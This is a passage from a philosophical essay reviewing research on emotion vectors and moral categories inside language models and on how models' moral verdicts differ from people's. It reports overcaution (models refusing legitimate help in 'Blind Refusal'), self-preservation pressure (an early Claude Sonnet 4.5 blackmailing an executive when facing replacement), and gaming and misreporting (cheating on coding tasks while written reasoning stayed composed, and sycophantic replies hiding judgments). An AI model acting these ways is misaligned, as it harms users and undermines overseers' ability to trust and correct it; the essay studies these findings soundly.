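All of these studies compare a model's answers with people's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead examined what happens inside a model before it answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

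They began by having the model write about 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character feels it. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. If *m*<sub>*e*</sub> is the average activity for stories about emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions, the "emotion vector" for *e* is

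*v*<sub>*e*</sub> = *m*<sub>*e*</sub> − *m*.

Finally, they removed from each vector the main patterns of activity that also appear in emotionally neutral text. Each resulting vector is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to one emotion, such as fear. The researchers can then track the concept of fear through any new text by measuring how far the model's activity points in that direction.

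The arrangement of the vectors resembled that of human emotions. Their main axis of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and another axis had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning might show the same pattern. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar arrangement in two smaller models, for both English and Chinese words.

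One test comes closer to what the perceptual theory says about fear. A cheerful user tells the model that he has taken some Tylenol, feels great and would like more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the later stages of processing, activity along the "terrified" vector was much higher for the dangerous dose. The user had expressed no fear, so the vector was responding to the danger, or at least to facts that make a situation dangerous, and not simply to an emotion in the text.

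The "angry" vector behaved similarly when a user asked how to increase spending on a mobile game among young, low-income people who already spent heavily on its games of chance. The vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would exploit them, and less active once it had refused. A person might well feel indignant at the same request. But human writers often express alarm or anger in such situations, so a network trained to predict their writing would probably learn to link such facts with those emotions. The result is therefore equally consistent with a system that detects the exploitation and one that has learned what makes people angry.

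Sofroniew and colleagues also changed how active the vectors were, a method called steering, and asked the model which activity it preferred in each of a series of pairs. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating, the kind used in chess, by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points.

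Steering also affected more serious behaviour. In one set of tests, the model played an office assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, while the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the research, notes that the written reasoning sometimes remained composed while the model cheated. In those cases, a reader of the text alone would have missed the vector's influence.

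The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they do not imply any subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so when the model writes a story, they follow the character's feelings. In conversations, the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. A system like this could in principle represent the patient's humiliation separately from the visitor's indignation, provided its training text had described both.

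The vectors are the kind of circuit that Lazar asked about in connection with sentimentalism. Kauppinen thinks that an emotion directs action and makes a value manifest. Steering with the "desperate" vector pushes the model towards certain actions, much as fear directs a person to get away, but nobody has shown that the vector makes any value manifest.

According to Anthropic, the model acquired the vectors in its first stage of training, on text largely written by people. Later training as an assistant made the vectors for "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and the vector for "enthusiastic" less active. If these representations give the model any access to value, that access is derivative, because the model learned them from people who had emotions and wrote about them.

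### Moral categories inside a model

A model that represents anger does not necessarily represent wrongness. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, published in August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson looked for representations of wrongness in three small models from the OLMo family. The study uses the six categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

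For each of six categories, Reblitz-Richardson paired 40 morally loaded sentences with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is moral or neutral. Each probe gives a direction in that activity, like the directions Anthropic's researchers found for emotions, and the angles between the six directions show how the model organises the categories. A cosine of 1 between every pair of directions would mean that the model has a single signal for moral content, and a cosine of 0 would mean that the categories have nothing in common.

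The average cosine was about 0.26, so the directions were distinct but shared a component. The average for six probes for non-moral features, such as tense and grammaticality, was only 0.013. The shared moral component appeared early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to a peak of 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly declined to 0.29.

Each probe classified every test sentence correctly at its best layer, but there were only 16 test sentences per category, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Accuracy was also at least 94% at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. The probes may therefore have relied partly on vocabulary, since a sentence about betrayal tends to contain different words from one about an ordinary meeting.

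Reblitz-Richardson then tested 300 short dilemmas, each of which sets two categories against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. If the model simply combined care and authority, the direction for such dilemmas would lie in the plane that the two categories define. About 12% of the direction lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes defined by unrelated categories. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as mainly a representation of the conflict itself, but acknowledges that the directions are also affected by a difference in style between the dilemmas, which were short narratives, and the original sentences, which were plain statements.

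Moral sentences are usually emotional as well, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that the study did not test whether the shared component represents morality or emotional charge. This is the most important limitation for the question about value. A report that a patient's wife has died is distressing even if nobody did anything wrong. If the shared component responded to it as strongly as to the mockery, the model would have retained information about what upsets people without separating wrongs from misfortunes. Testing the component on matched sentences about sad but innocent events would help show which it represents.

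In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of models, 14 from four families, and compared moral violations with breaches of mere convention. They derived a direction for each of five moral categories from short descriptions of wrongs, then checked whether Reddit posts that people had assigned to a category scored higher in the matching direction. All five directions separated the posts in all seven models that had only learned to predict text, though some of the separations were slight. In the weakest case, a post from the category may have outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

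Later training as an assistant altered these directions but did not create them. It strengthened the separation for care in one Llama model and weakened it for all five categories in one Qwen model. When Yu and colleagues steered the models, adding more of a direction steadily raised the model's scores for that category on a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because a probe may find information that the model never uses. But questionnaire answers are reports of what someone values, and showing that the directions influence such reports does not show that the reports are correct. Reblitz-Richardson's own steering tests were preliminary and did not include a comparison against random directions.

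### Two explanations of the same results

In each of these experiments, the network might represent the cruelty of an act or only that people would find it cruel. Cruelty and that reaction occur together in nearly all the training material, so the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. For example, the porter's act would activate the same directions either way.

A researcher could try to distinguish the two explanations using cases where people's first reactions are mistaken. She might describe the care worker's mockery, add that he and the patient share an old joke, and check whether activity along the "cruel" direction falls. If it stayed high, the model would be representing little more than people's first reaction. If it fell, a sceptic could reply that the model had predicted how better-informed people would react. To rule that out, she would need acts to which even well-informed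 people react wrongly, and a way of knowing that those reactions are wrong. On simple dispositionalism, there are no such acts and the two explanations are the same.

Brain-imaging studies of humans leave a similar question open. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which different moral concerns produced overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity. Tappolet and Müller could both accept those findings. A scan should show a pattern associated with injustice whether indignation is a perception of injustice or a response to an injustice the person has already noticed. We therefore can't tell from brain patterns whether people perceive value through emotion, and the same limit applies to patterns in a machine's network.

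Such experiments could still have had a negative result. If a network retained no information about whether the porter misdirected the patient for fun or by mistake, it could not have perceived that his act was wrong, or known or inferred it from the description. The models tested so far do retain information about feelings and moral categories, and steering shows that they use some of it.

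## Where models' moral verdicts are seen to differ from people's

Deployed language models learn from much more than emotional reactions. They learn first from ordinary text, then from the example conversations, preference ratings and written principles that developers use to turn them into assistants. Studies of their moral verdicts are therefore only indirect evidence about the reaction predictor.

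Researchers usually compare a model's moral verdicts with those of survey respondents or the users of an online forum, who wrote only a tiny part of the model's training text. Verdicts that differ from theirs may still match those of most people who wrote that text.

At least five causes could make a model's verdicts differ from people's.

| Cause | How it might affect the verdict on the porter | What would point to it |
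|---|---|---|
| Noise removed | People's anger varies with their mood, but the model's verdict does not | The model nearly always gives the answer that most people give |
| Pattern extended to a new case | People excuse a familiar hospital prank, but the model classes it with other humiliations | The verdict fits people's own verdicts on similar acts |
| Exaggeration | People are slightly harsher if the patient is old, and the model is much harsher | The model's preference has the same direction as people's but is stronger |
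| Developers' later training | The developer has rewarded replies that avoid blaming anyone | The difference appears or changes when the developer trains the model further |
| Sensitivity to wording | The verdict changes if the porter's account begins "Feeling ashamed" | The verdict changes although the act is the same |

A reaction predictor could differ from people for any of these reasons except later training, which it has not had.

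### Graded preferences that become nearly absolute

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) gave similar dilemmas to four language models. In one dilemma, the car can go straight and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Most of the models' preferences went in the same direction as people's, but many were stronger.

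bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They scored each preference by how much more often the chooser spares one kind of character than the other. People score 0.6 for group size, which means that they spare the larger group about 80% of the time and the smaller one about 20%. A score above 0.9 means sparing the larger group at least 95% of the time.

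| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Larger groups over smaller ones | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding people over law-breakers | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Takemoto suggests that models exaggerate because training often rewards confident predictions. He adds that much of their training text probably comes from Western countries, and researchers have linked those countries' individualism to a preference for saving more lives.

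The comparison is also between one model and a whole population. People's score of 0.6 is an average over individuals, many of whom may always spare the larger group. If 80% of people would spare it in a given dilemma, a model that always gives the most common answer will spare it every time. Ignoring the other 20% removes noise if they clicked carelessly, but hides a real disagreement if they meant what they chose. The average scores cannot show which is the case. Researchers could find out by giving the same people the same dilemmas twice, since careless answers would change more often than considered ones.

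Neither noise removal nor exaggeration can explain the last row of the table, because both preserve the direction of a preference. Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models favoured unfit people much more strongly than GPT-4 did (−0.5). They also favoured people of lower social status (−0.3, compared with 0.3 for humans). Training models not to discriminate by appearance or status could produce such reversals, but the study did not test this. It does show that a preference can reverse between versions of the same model. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7) and a later one strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7), although humans hardly distinguish between the two groups.

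Models gave similarly one-sided answers about organ transplants. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used 14 choices between two patients. In nine, the patients differed in only one attribute. The models more often settled on one answer where people's answers varied. Like people, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when the patients were otherwise alike, but they no longer matched people when the patients also differed in age and drinking habits. Exaggeration might also explain this mismatch, because if one attribute nearly always decides the choice, the others can't outweigh it.

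### Whether more capable models are closer to people

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongness of acts in 116 one-sentence descriptions, from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. One describes a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway, which closely resembles the mockery in the nursing home.

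On average, the models rated offences against care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models differed more from the American sample than the smaller or earlier ones did. The evidence for this trend is limited because it comes from a two-dimensional summary of the ratings and because Kirgis tested only two to six models per company.

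Kirgis says the design cannot show where in training the differences arise. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, which fits later training as the cause, but companies may also choose different training text. He suggests that the models differ from people on loyalty because developers train them to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but truthful. If this is right, the models are extending a rule about honesty that developers have strengthened, so two of the five causes would be acting together. The models may also have learned from people who differ from the average American.

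*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models' moral preferences were closer to people's. Takemoto calculated each model's overall distance from people across nine Moral Machine preferences. He tested 75 model configurations, the largest almost 4,000 times the size of the smallest, and the distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially if they were small.

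The two results may be compatible. A model that answered the Moral Machine at random would score zero on every preference, far from people's scores. Much of Takemoto's trend could therefore come from very small models failing to follow the dilemmas, whereas Kirgis tested mostly capable ones. However, Takemoto's larger models clustered closely around the falling trend, with no sign of moving away from people again. The studies also asked different questions. Nearly everyone agrees that saving five lives is better than saving one, but Americans disagree about how much loyalty and authority matter.

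### Taboo acts that harm nobody

Psychologists call it "moral dumbfounding" when people keep condemning a harmless but taboo act even though they can't say why it is wrong. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presents such scenarios to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models' judgments resembled people's but were slightly more lenient, and the models were less likely to say that someone should prevent the act.

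The variation in the models' ratings from case to case is more informative. Their ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong they judged it, but their ratings of its harm did not. People show the same pattern. The models had apparently learned which acts upset people, and they judged those acts wrong even when no one was harmed, as would a system that predicts people's reactions.

The slight leniency is harder to explain. It agrees with Kirgis's finding that models treat offences against sanctity as less serious, since his examples include a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. The models might be extending the familiar principle that harmless acts are not wrong to cases where most people make an exception. But a model that applied that principle consistently would judge acts by their harm, and these models did not. Their training data may also include psychologists'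 discussions of such scenarios, which often stress that people cannot justify condemning the acts. The study compared finished models with people, so its results do not separate these explanations from the effects of later training.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 worked as an agent and received requests to help with the taboo acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused explicitly malicious requests. Developers train assistants mainly to refuse harmful requests, so later training is a likely reason the model helped with acts it condemned.

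### Excusing the person who asks

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases where readers had not. However, the researchers had selected cases in which people blamed the writer, so any mistake a model made would have looked like leniency, even if the model was equally likely to be too harsh in other cases.

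*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a writer's behaviour independently with how they then replied to the writer as a user. Models that had judged the behaviour to be wrong often left that judgment out of the reply. Random mistakes cannot explain this result. The models still had the information that people would blame the writer, but something else determined what they said in the reply.

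*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested a small open model, SmolLM3, at successive stages of its training, using 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. The share of replies that validated the writer rose from 5% to 62% after the model was trained on example conversations, then fell to 52% after it was trained on preferences. In this model, the example conversations introduced most of the validation, and preference training, which people often blame for flattery, did not add to it. This is the most direct evidence about cause in this section, because the study measured the same model before and after each stage. But validating someone is not quite the same as judging that they did nothing wrong, and larger models may have learned to validate people in a different way.

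The 2025 study also found that participants who received affirming replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. If such people later supply the reactions used to train a new model, that model could learn the old model's leniency as if it were a human reaction.

### Taking the side of bad rules

Models can also be too strict. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that do not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Its 1,290 cases included rules imposed by an illegitimate authority, rules with unjust or absurd content, rules applied unfairly, and sound rules that the user had a good reason to break, as well as control cases with fair rules.

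Across 18 model configurations, the models gave usable help with only 25% of requests about bad rules, compared with 4% of requests about fair ones. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system, but the models failed to help with 60% of even the requests that did not.

No people answered the same requests, so the study does not directly measure how models and people differ. Its standard was that a reasonable person would immediately see that the rule was unjust. A language model applied that standard to every case, and two human reviewers then approved 98% of a sample of 200. Lazar would like to know how many of the questions would get helpful answers on online forums.

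The models often recognised the problem with the rule but still refused to help. According to the model that graded the replies, more than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers found that the grader identified such discussion too readily, so the true proportion is probably lower. Even so, the result suggests that many refusals did not come from a mistaken verdict about the rule. Moral verdicts were also a poor guide to behaviour on taboo acts, where GPT-5 had the opposite problem and helped with things it condemned.

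Lazar thinks the refusals come from later training, because training models to obey rules also makes them too keen to make users obey. Differences between companies' models support this explanation. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8–11% of the requests about bad rules, whereas Grok 4 helped with 58%. But Grok 4 also helped users evade a third of the fair rules, so it was no better at judging them. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering made almost no difference. The researchers did not test any model before its later training, so differences in the original training text could also explain the results. Comparing models at each stage of training might rule this out.

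The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, a similar comparison of companies' models on 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a doctor who wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a duty, and it differed most from other companies' models over honesty. Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that others refused. The GPT-5 models made the fewest outright errors but largely avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach more than the other models did when instructed to follow duties or to weigh consequences.

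Three models, all from companies whose models were being compared, graded the answers by majority vote. The Decoder mentions no human answers, so the results show how the models differ from one another, not which is closest to people. It is fairly clear, however, that Claude differs from people on honesty because its developer wanted it to. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. Anthropic also says that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character, so even models from one company may differ from people in different ways.

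### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. People have this bias, and some researchers suspect that models exaggerate it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites a finding by Cheung and colleagues that models amplify people's cognitive biases in moral decisions.

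Sauter and Schirmer's results show how difficult it is to isolate a preference for inaction. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages who can be saved only by killing its leader. Nineteen of the models usually followed the rule, and newer models from most companies did so more firmly than older ones. But following the rule in the hostage case means not killing anyone, so a model that respects rules and a model that prefers to do nothing will give the same answer. To separate the two, researchers would need dilemmas in which a rule requires someone to act, such as keeping a promise to rescue a person.

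The form of the question can also create a false preference. A model that tends to answer "no" will appear to favour inaction when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and action when asked "Should I leave the lever alone?" *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore looks for omission bias that stays the same across framings. Sauter and Schirmer similarly asked each question in three forms and with the options in both orders, so the wording is unlikely to explain their results.

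### Adding emotion to the description

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model's verdict changes when the person who acted mentions a feeling. They took 4,678 disputed situations from "Am I the Asshole", such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They produced two versions of each, one with a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying...") and one with a negative emotion, such as remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a seven-point scale.

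The models generally rated the act as more acceptable with a positive emotion and less acceptable with a negative one. The effect was largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. For GPT-5.1, the changes were only 0.12 and 0.24. In a second test, the models rated claims about what someone deserves, for example that a woman can expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary (reasonable) or because she has cheated on him (unreasonable). A negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups, compared with only 3% for GPT-5.1.

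Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show these systematic shifts, but their evidence is thin. Four people rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. These changes are about as large as GPT-5.1's. The main difference is that negative emotions made people slightly more forgiving. Also, the models saw each version separately, while each person rated all three versions of a situation and could have noticed that only the emotion had changed and kept their ratings consistent.

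The design shows that the models were sensitive to wording, since the act stayed the same, but this sensitivity may not all be a mistake. Remorse made acts more acceptable to the models although it is a negative emotion, and relief could make them less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows that someone admits a wrong, whereas relief suggests that they had expected to be caught. If so, the models were partly extending a human pattern, because people also forgive the remorseful more easily. Adding a neutral phrase, such as "On a Tuesday", would have shown how much the ratings change when the new words carry no moral information.

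In other circumstances, emotional descriptions do influence people. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas and showed each person only one version of each. When the description made a victim's suffering vivid, people became 11 percentage points more likely to favour breaking the rule. Replacing a stranger with a relative had a slightly larger effect (12 points), and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule had a smaller one (8 points). Most of the models also moved towards breaking the rule, but spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on them.

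A model could match people's verdicts on the original dilemmas and still respond differently when the details changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but the sizes of its shifts across dilemmas correlated only moderately with theirs (0.28 to 0.50). Twenty dilemmas are too few to measure such correlations precisely. The design also cannot show whether the models' greater response to benefits came from the text they were trained on or from later training, though the researchers found that letting models reason first made little difference.

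A model's verdict can depend on the language in which an act is described, as well as on the details given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. A hospital that translated the report on the porter before giving it to a model might therefore get a different verdict on the same act.

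## What a departure from human reactions is worth

Suppose staff in the nursing home often discuss a confused man's incontinence in front of him, as though he were not in the room. Most visitors who see this and most people who read about it are untroubled, but the system classifies it as wrong. Its verdict departs from the human reactions it learned from, and the manager has to decide whether to take it seriously.

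If an AI system derives all its moral authority from human reactions, it seems to lose that authority when it contradicts them, just as an interpreter has no authority to add a sentence the speaker never said. If the system's contradictory verdict still deserves some weight, something other than human reactions must support it, and the system's access to moral value is then not purely derivative.

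The first half of the dilemma is an especially serious problem for a pure reaction predictor, which only forecasts how angry people would be. If it forecasts 5.6 on a seven-point scale and the people who see the act average 1.5, the forecast is wrong. Nobody trained it to detect when people ought to be angrier than they are.

However, a system could rely on some human reactions to justify contradicting others, because people react to many acts, at different times and with different amounts of information. This option is missing from the dilemma, in which the system must either follow human reactions as a whole or contradict them.

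### Borrowing from other reactions

In the simplest case, a system disagrees with four visitors who happened to be in the room but agrees with the wider public. If the visitors were tired or distracted, the system has removed noise, and its authority comes from the wider public. Removing noise cannot explain the verdict about the incontinence, because the public is untroubled too. Any error left in so many people's reactions is mostly shared bias.

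People's reactions to other acts are more helpful. The same public might be indignant if staff discussed an alert patient's incontinence in front of him, or a colleague's weight in front of her. A system that had learned from those reactions might object to the conversation about the confused man because it resembles those cases. It would then be contradicting people's reaction to one act based on their reactions to many others, so its authority would still come from human reactions.

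But the resemblance may be misleading, because an alert patient understands what the staff are saying. If people are untroubled only because they wrongly think the confused man doesn't understand, they have made a factual mistake that anyone who knows him can correct. If he really doesn't understand, people may be right to treat the cases differently, or the conversation may be disrespectful anyway. Counting similar cases won't settle which, since a system that reasoned this way might object to surgery if it had learned about many stabbings and few operations.

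People also react to their own past reactions. A visitor who laughed at the care worker's mimicry may feel ashamed of laughing that evening. If the developer recorded both reactions, the system could learn what kinds of amusement or indifference people come to regret, and predict that they would regret laughing at the mimicry.

Later reactions are not always better, though. A student nurse might be appalled by such conversations in her first week and untroubled after a year. She has gained experience, but she may also have stopped noticing what appalled her. We can tell from the record that her reaction changed, but not whether it improved. A developer could give more weight to changes that followed new information than to those that followed repetition. That seems sensible, but it relies on a view about which conditions make a reaction trustworthy.

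### The ideal observer

Under Firth's ideal observer theory, if an AI system could predict how someone fully informed, impartial and consistent would react, it would have good grounds for contradicting people who are none of these things.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu drew on Firth in proposing an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, cite them on the human limitations such an advisor might help with. People cannot process all the relevant information, and gut reactions distort how they use the information they have. For example, someone may give to a charity in her own country because its cause moves her, although the money would do more good elsewhere. An advisor could gather the missing facts, point out the bias, and perhaps suggest a perspective nobody had considered.

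A language model has some of the ideal observer's traits. It has been trained on more text about dementia than most visitors have read, and it has no friends among the staff. But its only information about this man comes from the description, and a change of wording can alter its verdict. It also has no record of an ideal observer's reaction, so it can only estimate one.

A system can depart from everyone's actual reactions by extrapolating from them. Suppose that people who know little about dementia rate the staff's conversation at 1.5 for anger, patients' relatives at 3, and specialist nurses at 4.5. If anger rises with knowledge, a fully informed person might be angrier than anyone in the data. This is the most principled way to depart from human reactions while still relying on them. However, relatives also have personal loyalties, and nurses have learned professional rules, so knowledge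 may not explain the trend. The system must also assume that better-informed reactions are more trustworthy, which is part of a moral theory and not a pattern in the ratings.

Unlike Firth's observer, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would take account of the user's own moral principles. If the manager believes that patients deserve respect whether or not they understand what people say, the advisor could object to the conversation on the basis of that principle, even if the conversation had never bothered her. The advisor can therefore easily justify departing from her reactions, but only to someone whose principles are sound.

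### What an objection adds

Even without settling where an objection gets its authority, the manager can ask how much it should change her mind. Suppose that, given that people are untroubled by an act, the chance that it is wrong is 10%. Let *a* be the proportion of such acts that the system objects to when they are wrong, and *c* the proportion it objects to when they are innocent. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an act is wrong, given that people are untroubled and the system objects, is

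0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*c*).

If 100 of 1,000 acts that trouble nobody are wrong and 900 are innocent, a system that objects to 30% of the wrong acts and 5% of the innocent ones will object to 30 wrong acts and 45 innocent ones. Since 30 of its 75 objections are correct, an objection raises the chance that an act is wrong from 10% to 40%.

| Objects to wrong acts | Objects to innocent acts | Chance of wrongness if it objects | Chance of wrongness if it does not |
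|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A system can therefore be useful even if it misses most of the wrongs that people overlook and most of its objections are mistaken. A 40% chance that an act is wrong would not justify disciplining anyone, but it would justify watching how the man responds when staff talk about him. For an objection to be more likely right than mistaken, the system would have to object to wrong acts at more than nine times the rate it objects to innocent ones.

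The last row of the table shows the first half of the dilemma. If the system's only information about whether an act is wrong comes through people's reaction to that act, then once the manager knows their reaction, the system's objection gives her no further evidence. When it misjudges how people feel, it will object to wrong and innocent acts equally often. To do better, it needs another source of information. That source could be people's reactions to other acts, so an objection can be good evidence even if the system has no access to value of its own.

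Both rates cover only acts that don't trouble people. A system could match human reactions to theft, assault and the porter and still be useless for judging these acts, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to the value of its departures.

### Checking a moral expert

Nobody knows the two rates. The developer cannot measure them, or check the bridge premise, without independent access to moral truth, and anyone with that access would have little need for the system.

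McGrath raises this kind of difficulty for moral realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but they have no comparable way to check a supposed moral expert. Cholbi likewise argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian might therefore disagree about whether the system had passed the test, even if they agreed about everything it had done.

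Most existing tests avoid the problem by treating people's judgments as correct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or paid online workers. On such a test, a departure counts as a mistake even if the model is right. Only ten assessed whether verdicts were reasonable regardless of whether they matched a particular answer.

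As a partial check, a developer could train a system only on writing from before 1850, then ask it about practices that most people accepted then but condemn now, mixed with practices that people accepted at both times. If people today are right about those practices, the answers would give an estimate of how often the system objects to wrong practices and how often it objects to acceptable ones. But the old writing would include the minority who already objected, so a success might show only that the system had picked up their view. The system might do worse on a wrong that nobody had yet noticed.

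The manager could also test the objection by acting on it. If staff stopped discussing the man in front of him and he became calmer, that would be some evidence that the conversations had hurt him. The test would not reveal a wrong that leaves its victim no worse off, such as a joke about him that he never hears.

In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu proposes a more general method. Researchers would measure how often different psychological processes produce true beliefs, then use those rates to estimate how likely moral beliefs from the same processes are to be true. A developer might measure how often irrelevant wording misleads an AI system on factual questions, and trust its moral verdicts less if this happens often. This could expose faults without any moral assumptions, but it is less clear that it could establish reliability, since a process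 that works well for factual questions may work badly for moral ones.

If none of these checks shows that the system is a better judge than its user, she may have to treat it as an epistemic peer, about as well placed to judge as she is. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, this explains why moral deference seems suspicious in general. Deferring to a peer is odd on any subject, because there is no reason to prefer the peer's opinion to one's own. A peer's disagreement can still be a reason to think again, and the 40% figure would support no more than that.

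### Moral conversion

People sometimes reject a moral view that they and everyone around them had accepted. Hutton discusses such "moral conversions" in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023). As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in progress and thought it could justify capital punishment. Then he saw an execution in Paris and heard the severed heads thump into the box. He wrote that he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it.

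Hutton uses the case against Jonna Vance and Preston Werner, who explain moral perception as a tendency to pay attention to morally relevant facts. Hutton accepts that attention explains a good deal, such as why one subway passenger notices a standing woman's discomfort and another does not. But Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads, and it would not have been much of an objection if a friend had mentioned this in an argument about progress. Someone who only paid close attention to the facts would have applied his existing theory to them and continued to approve. Hutton concludes that explaining Tolstoy's change of mind requires a state with moral content, and proposes that this state is an emotion.

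A system without emotions seems to be in the same position as that attentive spectator. If it had learned only from people who approved of executions, it could describe the execution in detail but could not work out from the description that those people were wrong. An artificial advisor that applied the young Tolstoy's own principles would also have told him that the execution was justified.

The system might have any of three things in place of his horror. The most obvious is a record of other people's conversions. Tolstoy described his, and a language model that has read many such accounts could learn what kinds of experience lead people to abandon a moral view. It might then predict that visitors would stop approving of the staff's conversations if they spent a day sitting beside the man. Its objection would rest on emotions that people would have, so its access would still be derivative.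 This works only if the data include conversions prompted by something similar.

Conflict between moral beliefs is another possibility. Someone can give up a view because it contradicts a principle she holds more firmly, and a language model can find such contradictions without feeling anything. But Tolstoy's experience gave him a new moral starting point as well as a reason to rearrange his old ones. Hutton doubts that purely non-moral facts entail moral conclusions, except in trivial cases, so the system would need some moral premises to begin with, and those come from people.

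The third possibility, which is speculative, is that a model's internal representations of emotion could conflict with its verdict. If a model classified the staff's conversations as harmless, but its representation of anger became active whenever it read about them, a developer would have a reason to look at the conversations again. That representation might play part of the role that horror played for Tolstoy, but any access to value it gave the model would still be derivative.

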